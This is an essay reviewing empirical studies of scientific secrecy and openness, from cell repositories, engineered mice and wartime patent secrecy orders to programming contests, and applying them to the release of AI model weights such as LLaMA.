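Biologists also depend on cell lines, which are cells that laboratories keep growing for years. A researcher usually got one by asking a colleague, who might be a rival, and could not be certain which cells had arrived. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other lines widely used in the 1970s, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

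Public repositories called biological resource centres exist partly to solve this problem. They authenticate each deposit, preserve it and supply it to any researcher on standard terms. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia. Researchers tend to deposit important materials, so comparing deposited materials with others would be misleading. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, therefore looked for materials that had reached the collection for reasons unrelated to their promise.

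Furman and Stern found three collections of research materials that had moved. The Salk Institute began giving up its Tumor Immunology Bank in 1982 under funding pressure, and the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre had given up its Human Tumor Bank a year earlier in similar circumstances. The third collection began moving in 1994, when Adi Gazdar, the scientist who ran it, left the National Cancer Institute for a university in Texas. Furman and Stern traced 108 papers that had introduced materials in these collections, and matched each with a similar paper from the same journal and year.

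The match was far from perfect. In the 2010 manuscript, the papers tied to the collections had 112 per cent more citations a year than their controls, apart from any effect of the move. The main estimates therefore compare each paper with itself before and after the move. Citations rose by 125 per cent, or by 68 per cent when the estimate allowed the deposited papers a separate trend as they aged. For the published article, MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a range of 57 to 135 per cent across all the methods. The gain was about 40 per cent in the years just after the move and more than 125 per cent ten years later, at an age when biologists have stopped citing most papers.

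Furman and Stern also checked whether researchers had merely changed which paper they cited. If they had, related papers by the same scientists should have lost citations when the repository's catalogue cited a particular one. Those papers gained citations instead, which makes simple substitution unlikely, although the check covers only one kind of related work.

These percentages are larger than those for the mice, but they measure the effect of moving collections that were already open to other researchers and unrestricted by patents or transfer contracts. The repository added proof of identity, reliable supply, long-term storage and an entry in a well-known catalogue. The gain of 57 to 135 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the effect of releasing something secret. It shows that materials which are open in principle can still go largely unused, and that fixing this is cheap. Furman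 and Stern estimated that a deposit cost $10,000 and yielded roughly 10 to 41 extra citations over five years, or about $240 to $1,030 per citation, compared with $2,887 for a citation obtained by funding new research.

### Newcomers and unusual directions

Averages do not show who did the extra work, so Murray and colleagues divided each mouse's citations by whether the source had any earlier connection with that mouse. They checked the citing paper's last author (in biology, normally the head of the laboratory), its institution, its journal and the keywords a database had assigned to it. The table gives the changes after the agreements, as reported in the 2009 version of the paper.

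| Citations counted by | New to the mouse | Already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Last author | +38% | +13% |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Keyword | +26% | −8% |

The 13 per cent rise for established authors and the 8 per cent fall in familiar keywords are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Based on the sample's averages, laboratory heads who had never cited the mouse before account for roughly nine in ten of the extra citations.

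Research on a new mouse normally starts out varied and then narrows, as a few groups return to the same questions. Among mice introduced between 1992 and 1994, the rate of new keywords kept falling for the knock-outs but rose for the Cre-lox mice and Oncomice after the agreements. Restricted access had held back new lines of research much more than established ones.

The American Economic Association explains this by the cost of starting. A laboratory that already has a mouse can keep using it and tends to stay in its own specialism. A laboratory without one has to pay for access before it can test an unusual idea, which will probably fail.

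Murray and colleagues also offer a small model. Let α be the chance that the scientist already working on a line of research wants to take its next step, and p the chance that the step then succeeds. The line advances with probability αp. Openness allows someone from another line to take the step if the first scientist does not, and if the chance of that is φ, the probability becomes

[α + (1 − α)φ]p.

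With invented values of α = 0.5, p = 0.4 and φ = 0.2, the chance of an advance rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The gain is (1 − α)φp, so it is largest for the steps that people with access are least inclined to take, where α is small.

Authors count as new in these data if they have never used the particular mouse before, so a famous geneticist can be a newcomer. On the sample's averages, about three quarters of citations came from authors new to the mouse. In a stricter test that gives the opened mice their own trend, Aghion reports an immediate jump in citations of 12 per cent from new authors and 3 per cent from established ones, neither of them significant. Citations then grew by an extra 5.2 per cent a year from new authors and 4.6 per cent from established ones. Some of the growth among established authors must come from earlier newcomers who returned, since an author is new only once, but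 it is uncertain in this test whether citations rose more among newcomers.

The evidence from the cell cultures only partly supports the finding. After the move, citations from papers that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150 per cent, while citations from single-subject papers fell slightly. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98 per cent, but total citations grew at least as fast, so established users must have increased their work too.

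Unexpected uses can matter a great deal. In the late 1960s biologists found a heat-loving microbe, *Thermus aquaticus*, in the hot springs of Yellowstone, and the American Type Culture Collection stored it although it had no practical use. More than fifteen years later Kary Mullis, a company researcher, used it in developing the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize in 1993. Counting papers gives no extra weight to such a result, so a loss concentrated in unusual projects could do more harm than its share of citations suggests. It could also do less, because most odd ideas produce nothing useful.

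For AI, the pattern suggests that withholding weights would most hinder outsiders whose projects no developer has thought of or wants to fund.

### How far weights behave like mice

Restrictions on engineered mice and on AI models cut researchers off in similar ways, though some restrictions match more closely than others. Oncomice resemble downloadable weights under a licence that limits commercial use, since academics could get the mice but feared the consequences if their work led to a commercial application. Cre-lox mice are nearer to closed weights, except that a biologist could ask a colleague who had made one to share it, while an AI company's staff cannot share its weights.

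Research materials such as mice and cells differ from model weights most in how they are copied. Somebody has to breed, feed and ship mice, and a repository needs money every year to keep its cells alive. Weights are a file that anyone who has it can duplicate at almost no cost, and a user can check that a copy matches the original exactly. A downloadable model provides, at no extra cost, much of what the American Type Culture Collection added to its deposits. Hosted models are more like the old cell lines, because outsiders cannot check their identity.

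Because model weights are easy to copy, a release of weights should spread faster than a release of mice and be much harder to reverse. DuPont could have tightened its terms again for mice that the Jackson Laboratory had not yet shipped, but a developer that has published its weights can only withhold future models.

A laboratory that already keeps mice can keep an Oncomouse at little extra cost, but many groups that can download a large model cannot run it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A group whose chips hold 100 gigabytes each therefore needs at least ten of them to hold a single copy, and more to retrain it. The group can rent chips or pay a company that hosts the open weights, but then it must again spend money before it knows whether its idea works.

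The gains in the mouse study came from removing that kind of cost. Releasing the weights of a small model that runs on a single chip comes close to what the NIH achieved for academics. Releasing the weights of the largest models removes the legal barrier, but users must still pay for computing, so the newcomers are more likely to be well-funded companies and institutes than university laboratories with an unusual idea.

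## Secrecy and disclosure set by governments: two world wars and the 1999 US patent rule

When an AI company hides its training methods, outsiders cannot read about them, whereas biologists who could not get DuPont's mice could still read how to make them. The best evidence on the effects of losing access to methods comes from governments, which kept scientific and technical ideas from spreading in both world wars. In 1999 the United States instead made inventors publish sooner.

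### Inventions under wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940, soon after the fall of France, the US Congress allowed the patent office to keep an invention secret for as long as publication might harm the country's defence. An applicant who received a secrecy order could not disclose the invention, and the office stopped work on the patent. From 1941 the penalty for disclosure was up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Applicants could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment if they obtained a patent.

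Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (journal version 2023), used archives to trace which inventions the patent office kept secret. Patent examiners sent defence-related applications to specialists from four agencies, including the War Department. A recommendation from any one agency was enough for a secrecy order. One reviewer wrote that he asked whether an invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy. About 11,200 applications received orders, roughly one in 25 of those filed during the war. In the peak year, orders covered more than half of the applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 stayed in force, most of them on nuclear energy. The study excludes the atomic bomb project.

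Reviewers chose important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Because a plain comparison would therefore suggest that secrecy encouraged follow-on work, Gross relied on the orders' common end date, which meant that an invention filed in 1940 could stay hidden for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. On average the orders delayed patents filed in 1940 by two and a half years, those filed in 1943 by ten months, and those filed in 1945 by no measurable amount. For each filing year, Gross compared secret patents with others from the same field, including about 13,000 that reviewers had considered and cleared.

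Longer secrecy reduced follow-on work on the inventions of companies that had no government research contract. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than cleared ones ever to receive a citation, while their secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The difference of about 13 points is substantial, given that the average patent had an 86 per cent chance of a citation, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 22 points. The comparison assumes that reviewers kept the same standards throughout. They ordered secrecy for about 25 per cent of the applications they evaluated in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945. If they had begun to order secrecy for less important inventions, the estimate would be too low.

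Among companies that held contracts with the wartime research agency, the length of secrecy made no detectable difference. These companies could ask permission to show a secret invention to suppliers and other trusted firms, so the secrecy orders may not have isolated them as much as other companies.

Secrecy mostly delayed follow-on work rather than preventing it. Inventions that spent less time in secret were more likely to receive citations from patents filed three or four years later, but after that the difference faded. Secrecy mainly affected whether an invention received one or two citations and had no detectable effect on whether it received many, so inventors seem to have eventually built on the most useful ideas anyway. US patents began to list citations only in 1947, so the data miss any earlier follow-on work. Examiners also chose most of the citations, so a citation shows that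 two inventions were related but not that one inventor learned from the other.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross took 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945, and tracked their use in the text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, use of the words from secret patents followed the same trend as use of the others. In 1945, use of the secret patents' words jumped, and it stayed higher until at least 1955. This evidence is indirect because it measures what people published, not what they knew, so it would not show whether a spy had read a secret application.

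### Costs to the inventors

Companies that received many secrecy orders tended to leave the fields in which they had received them. Gross studied companies that had received at least one order, and compared their patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications that the office had made secret. A company whose applications in a field were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field between 1946 and 1950 than a company with almost no secret applications in it. The gap was still 25 points between 1956 and 1960, more than ten years after the orders ended.

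Small companies, with fewer than 20 patents before the war, accounted for much of this effect, and government contractors showed none. Patent data cannot show whether a company stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. Gross thinks the first is more likely, because large companies would normally be quicker to switch from patents to trade secrets, and they changed least. Once a small company had moved its staff and equipment to another field, moving back may have cost too much.

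Secrecy also kept products off the market. DuPont, then the largest American chemical company, received more secrecy orders than any other firm and regularly printed catalogues of its products. Gross searched five editions for 572 chemical terms that were new to patents in these years. About 10 per cent of the terms from patents never considered for secrecy appeared in a catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

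This evidence does not establish how much the orders slowed whole fields. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross had no good comparison group for estimating how fast they would have grown without the orders.

### Scientists cut off from enemy research

The secrecy orders hid individual inventions, but in the First World War scientists lost easy access to almost all recent work from the other side. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how this affected their research.

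Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of colleagues from Germany and its former allies, which at first shut them out of most international conferences and lasted until June 1926. Each side lost a great deal, since German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and British and French scientists together had won 35 per cent.

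After 1914, scientists cited far less recent research from the enemy camp. Its share of their references, relative to the share from their own country, fell 85 per cent from its pre-war level. They went on citing enemy research from before the war, which suggests they were not leaving out the newer work from spite. Iaria and colleagues conclude that they mostly did not know about it.

Some scientists had depended on that work more than others. Before the war, US biochemists took 32 per cent of their citations of leading research from what became the enemy camp, chiefly Germany, while US biologists took only 6 per cent. Iaria and colleagues calculated this dependence for each field in each country, then used a difference-in-differences design to compare the output of 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. All of these scientists lived through the war, but some lost more of their sources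 than others.

After 1914, US biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year in leading journals, relative to US biologists. Given the standard error, the drop could be anywhere from about 9 to 57 per cent. Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, published 55 per cent fewer papers than the estimate implies for a field that relied only on leading research from its own country.

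Important work declined at least as much. Iaria and colleagues identified the paper most likely to have earned each Nobel nominee a nomination. In a field like US biochemistry, a scientist's chance of writing such a paper in a given year had been about one in a thousand, and the estimated fall was as large as that chance. The sample included only 234 nominees, so this result rests on few papers.

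Iaria and colleagues also counted new scientific terms, such as "isotope" and "magnetron", and searched for them in US patents granted 15 to 30 years later. Scientists who had relied on enemy research introduced fewer new terms, and those terms appeared less often in patents. The study did not count patents the scientists held themselves, so this result measures how useful their science was to inventors.

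A small amount of research accounted for much of the loss. Iaria and colleagues found that dependence on the most-cited 1 per cent of research reduced output at least twice as much as dependence on the top 3 per cent. Scientists who had been more productive than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, but the less productive scientists lost more in proportion to their pre-war output.

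The war could have harmed these scientists in other ways, so Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same broad field and camp, accounted for deaths and for fighting on a country's soil, and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. The results held. The researchers also found a similar decline within the United States, where no battles took place, although it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

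Scientists who had relied on research from other countries in their own camp lost about half as much output as those who had relied on enemy research, but the study cannot firmly distinguish the two losses. It also cannot separate the effect of late journals from that of missing conferences, visits and letters. The relative output of scientists who had relied on enemy research had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended and three years after German journals were again arriving almost on time.

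### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

The 1999 American Inventor's Protection Act provides evidence from ordinary commercial research. Before it took effect, patent applications stayed secret until the patent was granted, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The Act required the US patent office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Inventors could opt out if they gave up patent protection abroad, but only about 8 per cent did. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the US Senate to oppose the change, warning that it would harm inventors and discourage new inventions.

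Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 US patents with applications that the same inventors had filed in Europe for the same inventions. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the 1999 rule changed only the US side of each pair. Pairing filings for the same invention removes differences in quality. The comparison probably understates the effect of disclosure, since anyone could already read the European version. The effect was larger in a comparison with Japanese applications, presumably because fewer American inventors could read them.

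US patents received 5.7 per cent more citations over five years, and 14.7 per cent more over ten, than the change in their European counterparts would predict. The old rule had therefore reduced ten-year citations by about 13 per cent (1 ÷ 1.147 ≈ 0.87). Hegde and colleagues counted citations from the date each patent became public, so the gain does not come simply from a longer period in which to collect them. Citations from the inventors' own companies, which already knew about the inventions, did not rise significantly.

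The wait for follow-on work also shortened. The first application to cite a US patent had typically come 30 to 33 months after the original application. Hegde and colleagues estimate that such waits fell by 25 to 29 per cent, which implies that the next related invention arrived about eight to ten months sooner. The law had brought publication forward by about two years according to the working paper, or about a year and a half according to the journal version by Hegde and colleagues (2023). On these figures, each month of secrecy delayed the next related invention by a third to a half of a month.

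The delay in follow-on work was shorter than the period of secrecy, partly because secrecy did not stop other people from inventing similar things. The average wait for a citing application was shorter than the average time to a grant, so some of the later inventors must have filed while the earlier application was still secret, having either worked independently or learned of the idea in some other way.

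The effect was larger in fields where the patent office had been slowest and in fields where more inventors opted out of early publication. *Forced Out of the Closet*, a study of patents from 1976 to 1996, had predicted that the law would matter most for major inventions, because their applications take longest to process. Earlier disclosure also helped inventors find customers. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reported that biomedical companies signed licences about 10 months sooner after the change.

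The laureates' fears do not seem to have come true. US patenting rose by 6.2 per cent relative to the European comparison. Companies in fields that had long publication delays also raised their research spending, by 4 per cent for every 16 months the law cut from the delay. But useful invention probably rose by less than patenting did, because patents after the law drew on a narrower range of earlier work and their owners were less likely to pay to keep them in force.

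### Duplicated research

Congress also wanted the 1999 law to stop American companies from paying for research that somebody else had already done. According to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, Thomas Edison tried two thousand materials before finding a filament for his light bulb, and his patent made the method public for others to build on. If he had kept it secret, each of his rivals might have had to repeat the search.

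Hegde and colleagues use a simple model to describe the waste from duplicated inventions. Developing an invention for a patent costs an inventor *c*, and the investment is worthless if somebody has already applied for the same thing, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. If applications are secret, the inventor always pays *c* and learns of any duplicate afterwards. If applications are public, the inventor checks first and pays only when there is no duplicate, so the expected cost falls to *qc*, an average saving of (1 − *q*)*c*. With a hypothetical cost of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of a duplicate, publication saves an average of $100,000 per project. The chance of a duplicate rises when several rivals work in secret.

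To look for this saving, Hegde and colleagues compared each patent with those other inventors filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. After the law, the most similar pairs became less alike, while less similar pairs became more alike. One would expect this if inventors read their rivals' applications and built on them instead of repeating them. Another study, which they cite, counted how often examiners rejected applications for lack of novelty and also found less duplication.

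The measurable saving was small. Before the law, applicants abandoned about a quarter of their applications. The abandonment rate then fell by up to 1.3 percentage points relative to its earlier trend, in a simple before-and-after comparison without the European patents. But this figure covers only duplicates that reached the patent office, so it leaves out companies that discovered the overlap earlier or never applied for a patent.

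Patents also do not reveal failed experiments. These may be a large part of the duplicated work at AI companies, because a team that knows which training methods fail can save the computing time needed to test them. The 1999 law led to the publication of successful inventions, so its effect on duplication cannot be used to estimate how much companies could save by sharing their failures. Repeating work can also be useful, since a second team may catch a mistake or find a better method. The forum post on closed-door safety research predicted duplicated work in AI. The patent data support the direction of that prediction but give little indication of how much duplication to expect.

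### How long access was lost, and by whom

| | US secrecy orders, 1940–1945 | War and boycott, 1914–1926 | US patent applications before the 1999 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders lost | Single inventions | Most recent research from the enemy camp, and contact with its scientists | Single inventions |
| Length | A few months to five years | Journals up to 16 months late, then about three months | 18 to 24 months longer than under the new law |
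| Who lost access | Everyone except the government and trusted firms | Scientists on the other side | Rival inventors, unless they read the foreign version |
| Estimated loss | 13 points in the chance of any citation, for firms without contracts | About a third of papers, for US biochemists relative to biologists | About 13 per cent of ten-year citations |
| Persistence | Follow-on work recovered after three to four years | Output still lower in 1930 | Not measured |

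The length of the delay does not explain the differences between these results. German journals reached Harvard at most about 16 months late, a shorter delay than the additional secrecy under the old patent rule, yet US biochemists' output fell much more. The losses are not in the same units, since one is measured in papers by a scientist and the other in citations of an invention. But the war and the boycott also cut off access to far more at once. An inventor who could not see one application could still read thousands of other patents, while a biochemist lost the leading work in the field and the chance to talk to the people producing it.

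Of these cases, the secrecy orders concealed ideas most completely, but they least resemble an AI company's choice to hide its methods. They stopped inventors from selling their own inventions, which probably explains why small companies left the affected fields. An AI company that hides a training method can still use it to build models and sell access to them. The only findings that apply to AI are the results on follow-on work and the indication that firms able to share with one another lost little.

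For secrecy between leading developers, the 1999 law is a better guide than the wartime cases because it concerned commercial rivals who worked on similar problems and could often reach the same idea independently. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers resembles a short version of the old patent rule. If the effect of a delay is proportional to its length, six months of secrecy would delay the next related invention by two to three months and reduce ten-year citations by 3 or 4 per cent. The evidence from the law does not establish that the effect is proportional, and six months is a larger part of an idea's useful life in AI than in most fields that rely on patents. An unpublished training recipe may also stay secret indefinitely, whereas successful patent applications eventually became public.

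University groups and small companies resemble the US biochemists more closely, because they depend on leading work that other people produce. They can follow other developers if one stops publishing, but if most leading developers stop at about the same time, they lose access to much of the frontier at once, as scientists did in 1914. Their position is better in that companies still release open-weight models and researchers still publish papers. However, Harvard's German journals eventually arrived, while the work that AI developers withhold may never be published.

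## Programming contests that hid the leading solutions

Wartime secrecy and delays in receiving journals reduced follow-on research, but historians can count only the papers and patents that resulted, not the failed attempts. Programming contests record every attempt and its score, and the organisers decide whether contestants can read one another's code. A leading program that rivals cannot read is the closest measured equivalent of an unpublished AI method. The software company MathWorks ran 19 such contests between 1998 and 2012, and from 2004 it hid the code for the first two days of each contest.

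### How the contests worked

Each contest lasted about a week and set one problem that nobody could solve exactly in that time. The best-known example was the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Contestants wrote programs that searched for a good route, and a MathWorks computer scored each program mainly on the quality of its answers and its speed. An average contest drew about 120 people and 2,400 entries, according to Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*.

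While the code was visible, anyone could open the leading program, change a line and submit it under their own name. *In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2016), an essay that one of the organisers first published in 2004, calls such a small change a tweak. In its example, a contestant replaces a written-out list of the numbers from one to ten with a shorter command that produces the same list faster. This takes a few minutes and may be enough to win first place, at least briefly. The prizes were small items such as T-shirts and caps, so people competed mostly for reputation.

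In the first six contests, everyone could read a program as soon as the computer had scored it. The later contests had three stages. *MATLAB Programming Contest* (Poh, 2005), an announcement of that May's contest, calls them darkness, twilight and daylight. Contestants could see neither code nor scores on the first day, only scores on the second, and both from the third day on.

### Records with and without the leading code

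Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed 45,914 entries to the 19 contests and counted an entry as a record if it beat every earlier entry in its contest. They compared the hidden days of the later contests with the same stretch of the fully open contests and with the later contests' own open days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases over the same interval, which means hidden phases had about 57 per cent fewer. This is a much larger loss than the 20 to 30 per cent that Williams reported for Celera's genes, although a contest record is not equivalent to a paper.

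Part of the gap probably arose because contestants could not see even their own scores on the first day, so they could not tell whether a change had helped. That would have slowed them even if no code had been hidden.

The fully open contests all took place before 2004 and set different problems from the later ones, so comparing the two groups may also pick up other differences between them. Comparing two phases of one contest avoids this problem, but on the third day contestants received everything their rivals had written in the first two. Some of the records that followed must have come from combining these ideas, and would have come earlier in a contest that was open from the start. On the other hand, records usually become harder to set as a contest goes on, which would make the open phase look less productive than it was. The figure of 2.3 is therefore good evidence of the direction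 of the effect but weaker evidence of its size.

### Fresh starts and refinements

Yin and Wang explain the difference with a model that has one adjustable parameter, *p*, the probability that an attempt starts fresh instead of refining the best solution so far. The model treats a solution as a very large number of components, each scored between 0 and 1, and its performance as a weighted sum of those scores. A fresh start draws a new random score for every component, while a refinement redraws the score of only one. After a refinement succeeds, the next one redraws a different component.

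If every attempt were a fresh start, records would soon become rare. All *n* attempts would come from the same distribution, so each would be equally likely to be the best, and the latest would be a record with probability 1/*n*. The expected number of records after *n* attempts is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows roughly as the natural logarithm of *n*. A thousand attempts would yield about seven records on average.

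Refinements keep the chance of a record much higher. A component that nobody has worked on has only one earlier version, so the first new draw has an even chance of beating it. If that fails, the next has a chance of one in three, then one in four, and the probability that *w* draws in a row all fail is 1/(*w* + 1). Long runs of failures do happen, but over *n* attempts the average wait for a record is only about ln *n*, and after each success the search moves to a component that is easy to improve. Refinements alone would therefore produce about *n*/ln *n* records, or about 145 in a thousand attempts.

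With both kinds of attempt, and constants left out, the number of records after *n* attempts is roughly

(1 − *p*) × *n*/ln *n* + *p* × ln *n*.

When the best solution is hidden, only its owner can refine it. Other contestants can start afresh or improve their own weaker programs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all attempts in an open contest refine the best solution and the other half start afresh (*p* = 0.5), and that the record holder makes 40 per cent of all attempts. A thousand attempts then produce about 76 records. If the code is hidden and everyone else has to start afresh, only 20 per cent of attempts are refinements, *p* rises to 0.8, and the number of records falls to about 34.

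The loss depends on what share of the attempts outsiders make. If the record holder made only 10 per cent of the attempts, the number of records would fall to about 14. The loss in a real contest would be smaller, because outsiders who improve their own programs sometimes overtake the leader. Still, the calculation suggests that secrecy harms a field least when the people who know the best method already do most of the work.

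Yin and Wang tested the model on more than 6.8 million attempts in nine settings, including superconducting materials, protein structures and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and accumulated faster than fresh starts alone would allow but more slowly than attempts did. This is good evidence for the model's general form, a mixture of fresh starts and refinements, but most of the data have no bearing on secrecy.

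### The advantage of holding the best solution

When the best solution is hidden, the record holder can keep refining it, while everyone else has to beat a program they cannot see. In the model, the holder's chance of setting a new record on the next attempt falls roughly as 1/ln *n*, and everyone else's falls roughly as 1/*n*. The table gives both at two points in a contest. Its values show how fast each chance declines, but they are not actual probabilities because they leave out constants.

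| Attempts so far | Record holder, 1/ln *n* | Everyone else, 1/*n* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.01 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.109 | 0.0001 | 1,086 |

Between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth attempt, the record holder's chance halves while everyone else's falls to a hundredth of what it was, so the holder's relative advantage grows fiftyfold. On this account, the advantage lasts as long as the secret does and grows as the field tries more things.

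Yin and Wang tested this part of the model on other contests, data-science competitions in which entrants could not see one another's solutions. Current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly as 1/*n*.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison of open and hidden phases, because nobody assigned the record at random. Record holders are likely to be more skilled and to work harder, and they would probably set more records than others even if all the code were public. In the MathWorks contests, where the code was visible most of the time, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* that only 22 per cent of entrants ever took the lead, and that these people submitted on average ten times as many entries as the rest. The entrants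 most likely to lead were those who sometimes copied the best program closely and sometimes departed from it, so access to the code helped most when they also had ideas of their own.

### An experiment with early and late disclosure

The model treats the number of attempts as fixed, but openness may change how many people try. If rivals can copy a good idea as soon as its author submits it, the author has less reason to work on it. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this with a field experiment on TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Contestants had to write a program that would label 100,000 genetic sequences quickly and accurately, a problem that came from Harvard Medical School.

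Boudreau and Lakhani ranked 733 volunteers by skill rating, took them three at a time in that order, and randomly assigned one of each three to each of three groups. In the early-disclosure group, everyone could read every submission immediately. In the late-disclosure group, nobody could read anyone else's code until the two-week contest ended. The mixed group worked in secret for the first week and in the open for the second. Scores are scaled so that the best in the experiment is 100.

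| | Late disclosure | Mixed | Early disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Early disclosure discouraged participation. In the early-disclosure group, 14 per cent submitted anything, compared with 19 per cent of the late-disclosure group, and the early-disclosure group submitted less than a third as many programs. Those who took part also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 on average against 14.1, though only 60 per cent of them answered that question.

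The early-disclosure group's best program was nevertheless 41 per cent better. Thirty of the 33 people who submitted in this group had read other people's code, opening 34 programs each on average, and their scores tended to rise together. In the late-disclosure group, scores stayed scattered and many people put work into poor approaches. The gain from early disclosure went to the strongest entrants. The cutoff for the top tenth of scores was 94 with early disclosure and 47 with late disclosure, but the median was slightly higher with late disclosure.

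The prize rules explain some of the difference in effort. Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes. In the late-disclosure group, all of it went to the top five, but in the early-disclosure group, half went to people whose code the winners said they had used, so finishing first paid half as much. Boudreau and Lakhani chose this split to reward both the inventor of an idea and those who improved it, and a different split might have discouraged fewer people.

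There was also only one contest in each condition, so a single brilliant entrant could have changed the best score. The mixed group fell between the other two on participation, submissions, approaches and best score, which is somewhat reassuring. In this experiment, unlike the MathWorks comparison, every group could see scores throughout, so missing feedback cannot explain the results. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that early disclosure will produce better solutions elsewhere, and expect only the trade-off between reuse and incentives to be general.

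Openness also narrowed the search. The early-disclosure group tried 19 approaches instead of 27. When approaches were ranked by the best score anyone had achieved with them, all the group's submissions used ones in the top half. Miu and colleagues saw the same convergence in the MathWorks contests, where the variety of code fell as people copied the leader. In the discussion under Poh's announcement, a contestant said he had noticed when the hidden phase ended that three of the top entries, including his own, looked different in style.

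Easier access to engineered mice widened the range of research rather than narrowing it, probably because biologists could choose their own questions, while contestants all worked on the same one. Convergence saves effort when the leading approach is the right one, but if there is a better one, researchers who can see the leading approach may take longer to find it.

### From contest entries to AI experiments

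Yin and Wang extend their argument to AI. They predict that developers who release architectures, code or weights will help advances accumulate faster, and that developers who keep their best work secret will get further ahead of those who cannot see it. Their data include 10,439 AI algorithms for 385 tasks, but they used these to test the general pattern of records and did not compare open with closed AI development.

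Programming contests make openness look more powerful than it would be in AI, because a contest entry costs almost nothing. Anyone who could see the leading MathWorks program could try to improve it within minutes. Testing a change to a new training recipe may take a great deal of computing power, so publishing the recipe would mainly help rivals who can afford the experiments. Released weights are closer to a contest program, at least for small models. High costs are also a reason for openness, since repeating an experiment that a secretive developer already knows to have failed wastes more money than a failed contest entry.

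The number of records is also a poor measure of how much the best solution improved. In a 2018 study, Miu and colleagues divided the record-setting entries with visible code into tweaks and leaps. A leap was a program very different from the previous leader. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1, but on a common scale the average tweak improved the score by 0.0003 and the average leap by 0.0033. Sixteen tweaks and one leap would therefore improve the score by 0.0081, with the leap contributing about 40 per cent.

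If hiding the code cut these 17 records by a factor of 2.3, about 7.4 would remain. If all the lost records were tweaks, the remaining ones would improve the score by about 0.0052, which is 36 per cent less than all 17 did, even though there would be 57 per cent fewer records. This is only a rough illustration, because individual gains varied enormously around these averages and a leap also creates new opportunities for tweaks. But hiding the code probably slowed progress by less than a factor of 2.3.

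Early disclosure also reduced effort on TopCoder, even though only $1,000 a week was at stake. A company paying for a large training run has much more to lose from copying, so forced disclosure could reduce investment by more than early disclosure reduced contest entries.

Outsiders in AI have more access than contestants had in the hidden phase. They can see benchmark scores and use many closed models, so their position is closer to the second day of a MathWorks contest than to the first. They can also refine open-weight models, the best of which have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A contestant who could read a slightly out-of-date version of the leading program would have lost much less than one who could read nothing, but the MathWorks contests never included that case.

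## The release of LLaMA and what researchers do with open weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered AI researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that was good but not the best of its time. The MathWorks contests had no comparable case. An economist has since estimated how much research activity followed the release, which makes LLaMA the closest case in AI to the studies of genes and mice.

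### How the weights got out

According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to train large models. It made four versions, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and the smaller ones were the most useful to these researchers. Willison's *Introducing LLaMA* quotes the developers' report that the 13-billion-weight version could run on a single graphics chip and beat GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model ten times its size, on most benchmarks.

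Meta licensed LLaMA only for non-commercial research and decided case by case which applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories would get access. It lost this control after about a week. In early March somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, CyberScoop reported. The leak did not change the licence, so for several months anyone could get the weights but only approved researchers had permission to use them. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, on terms that allowed commercial use.

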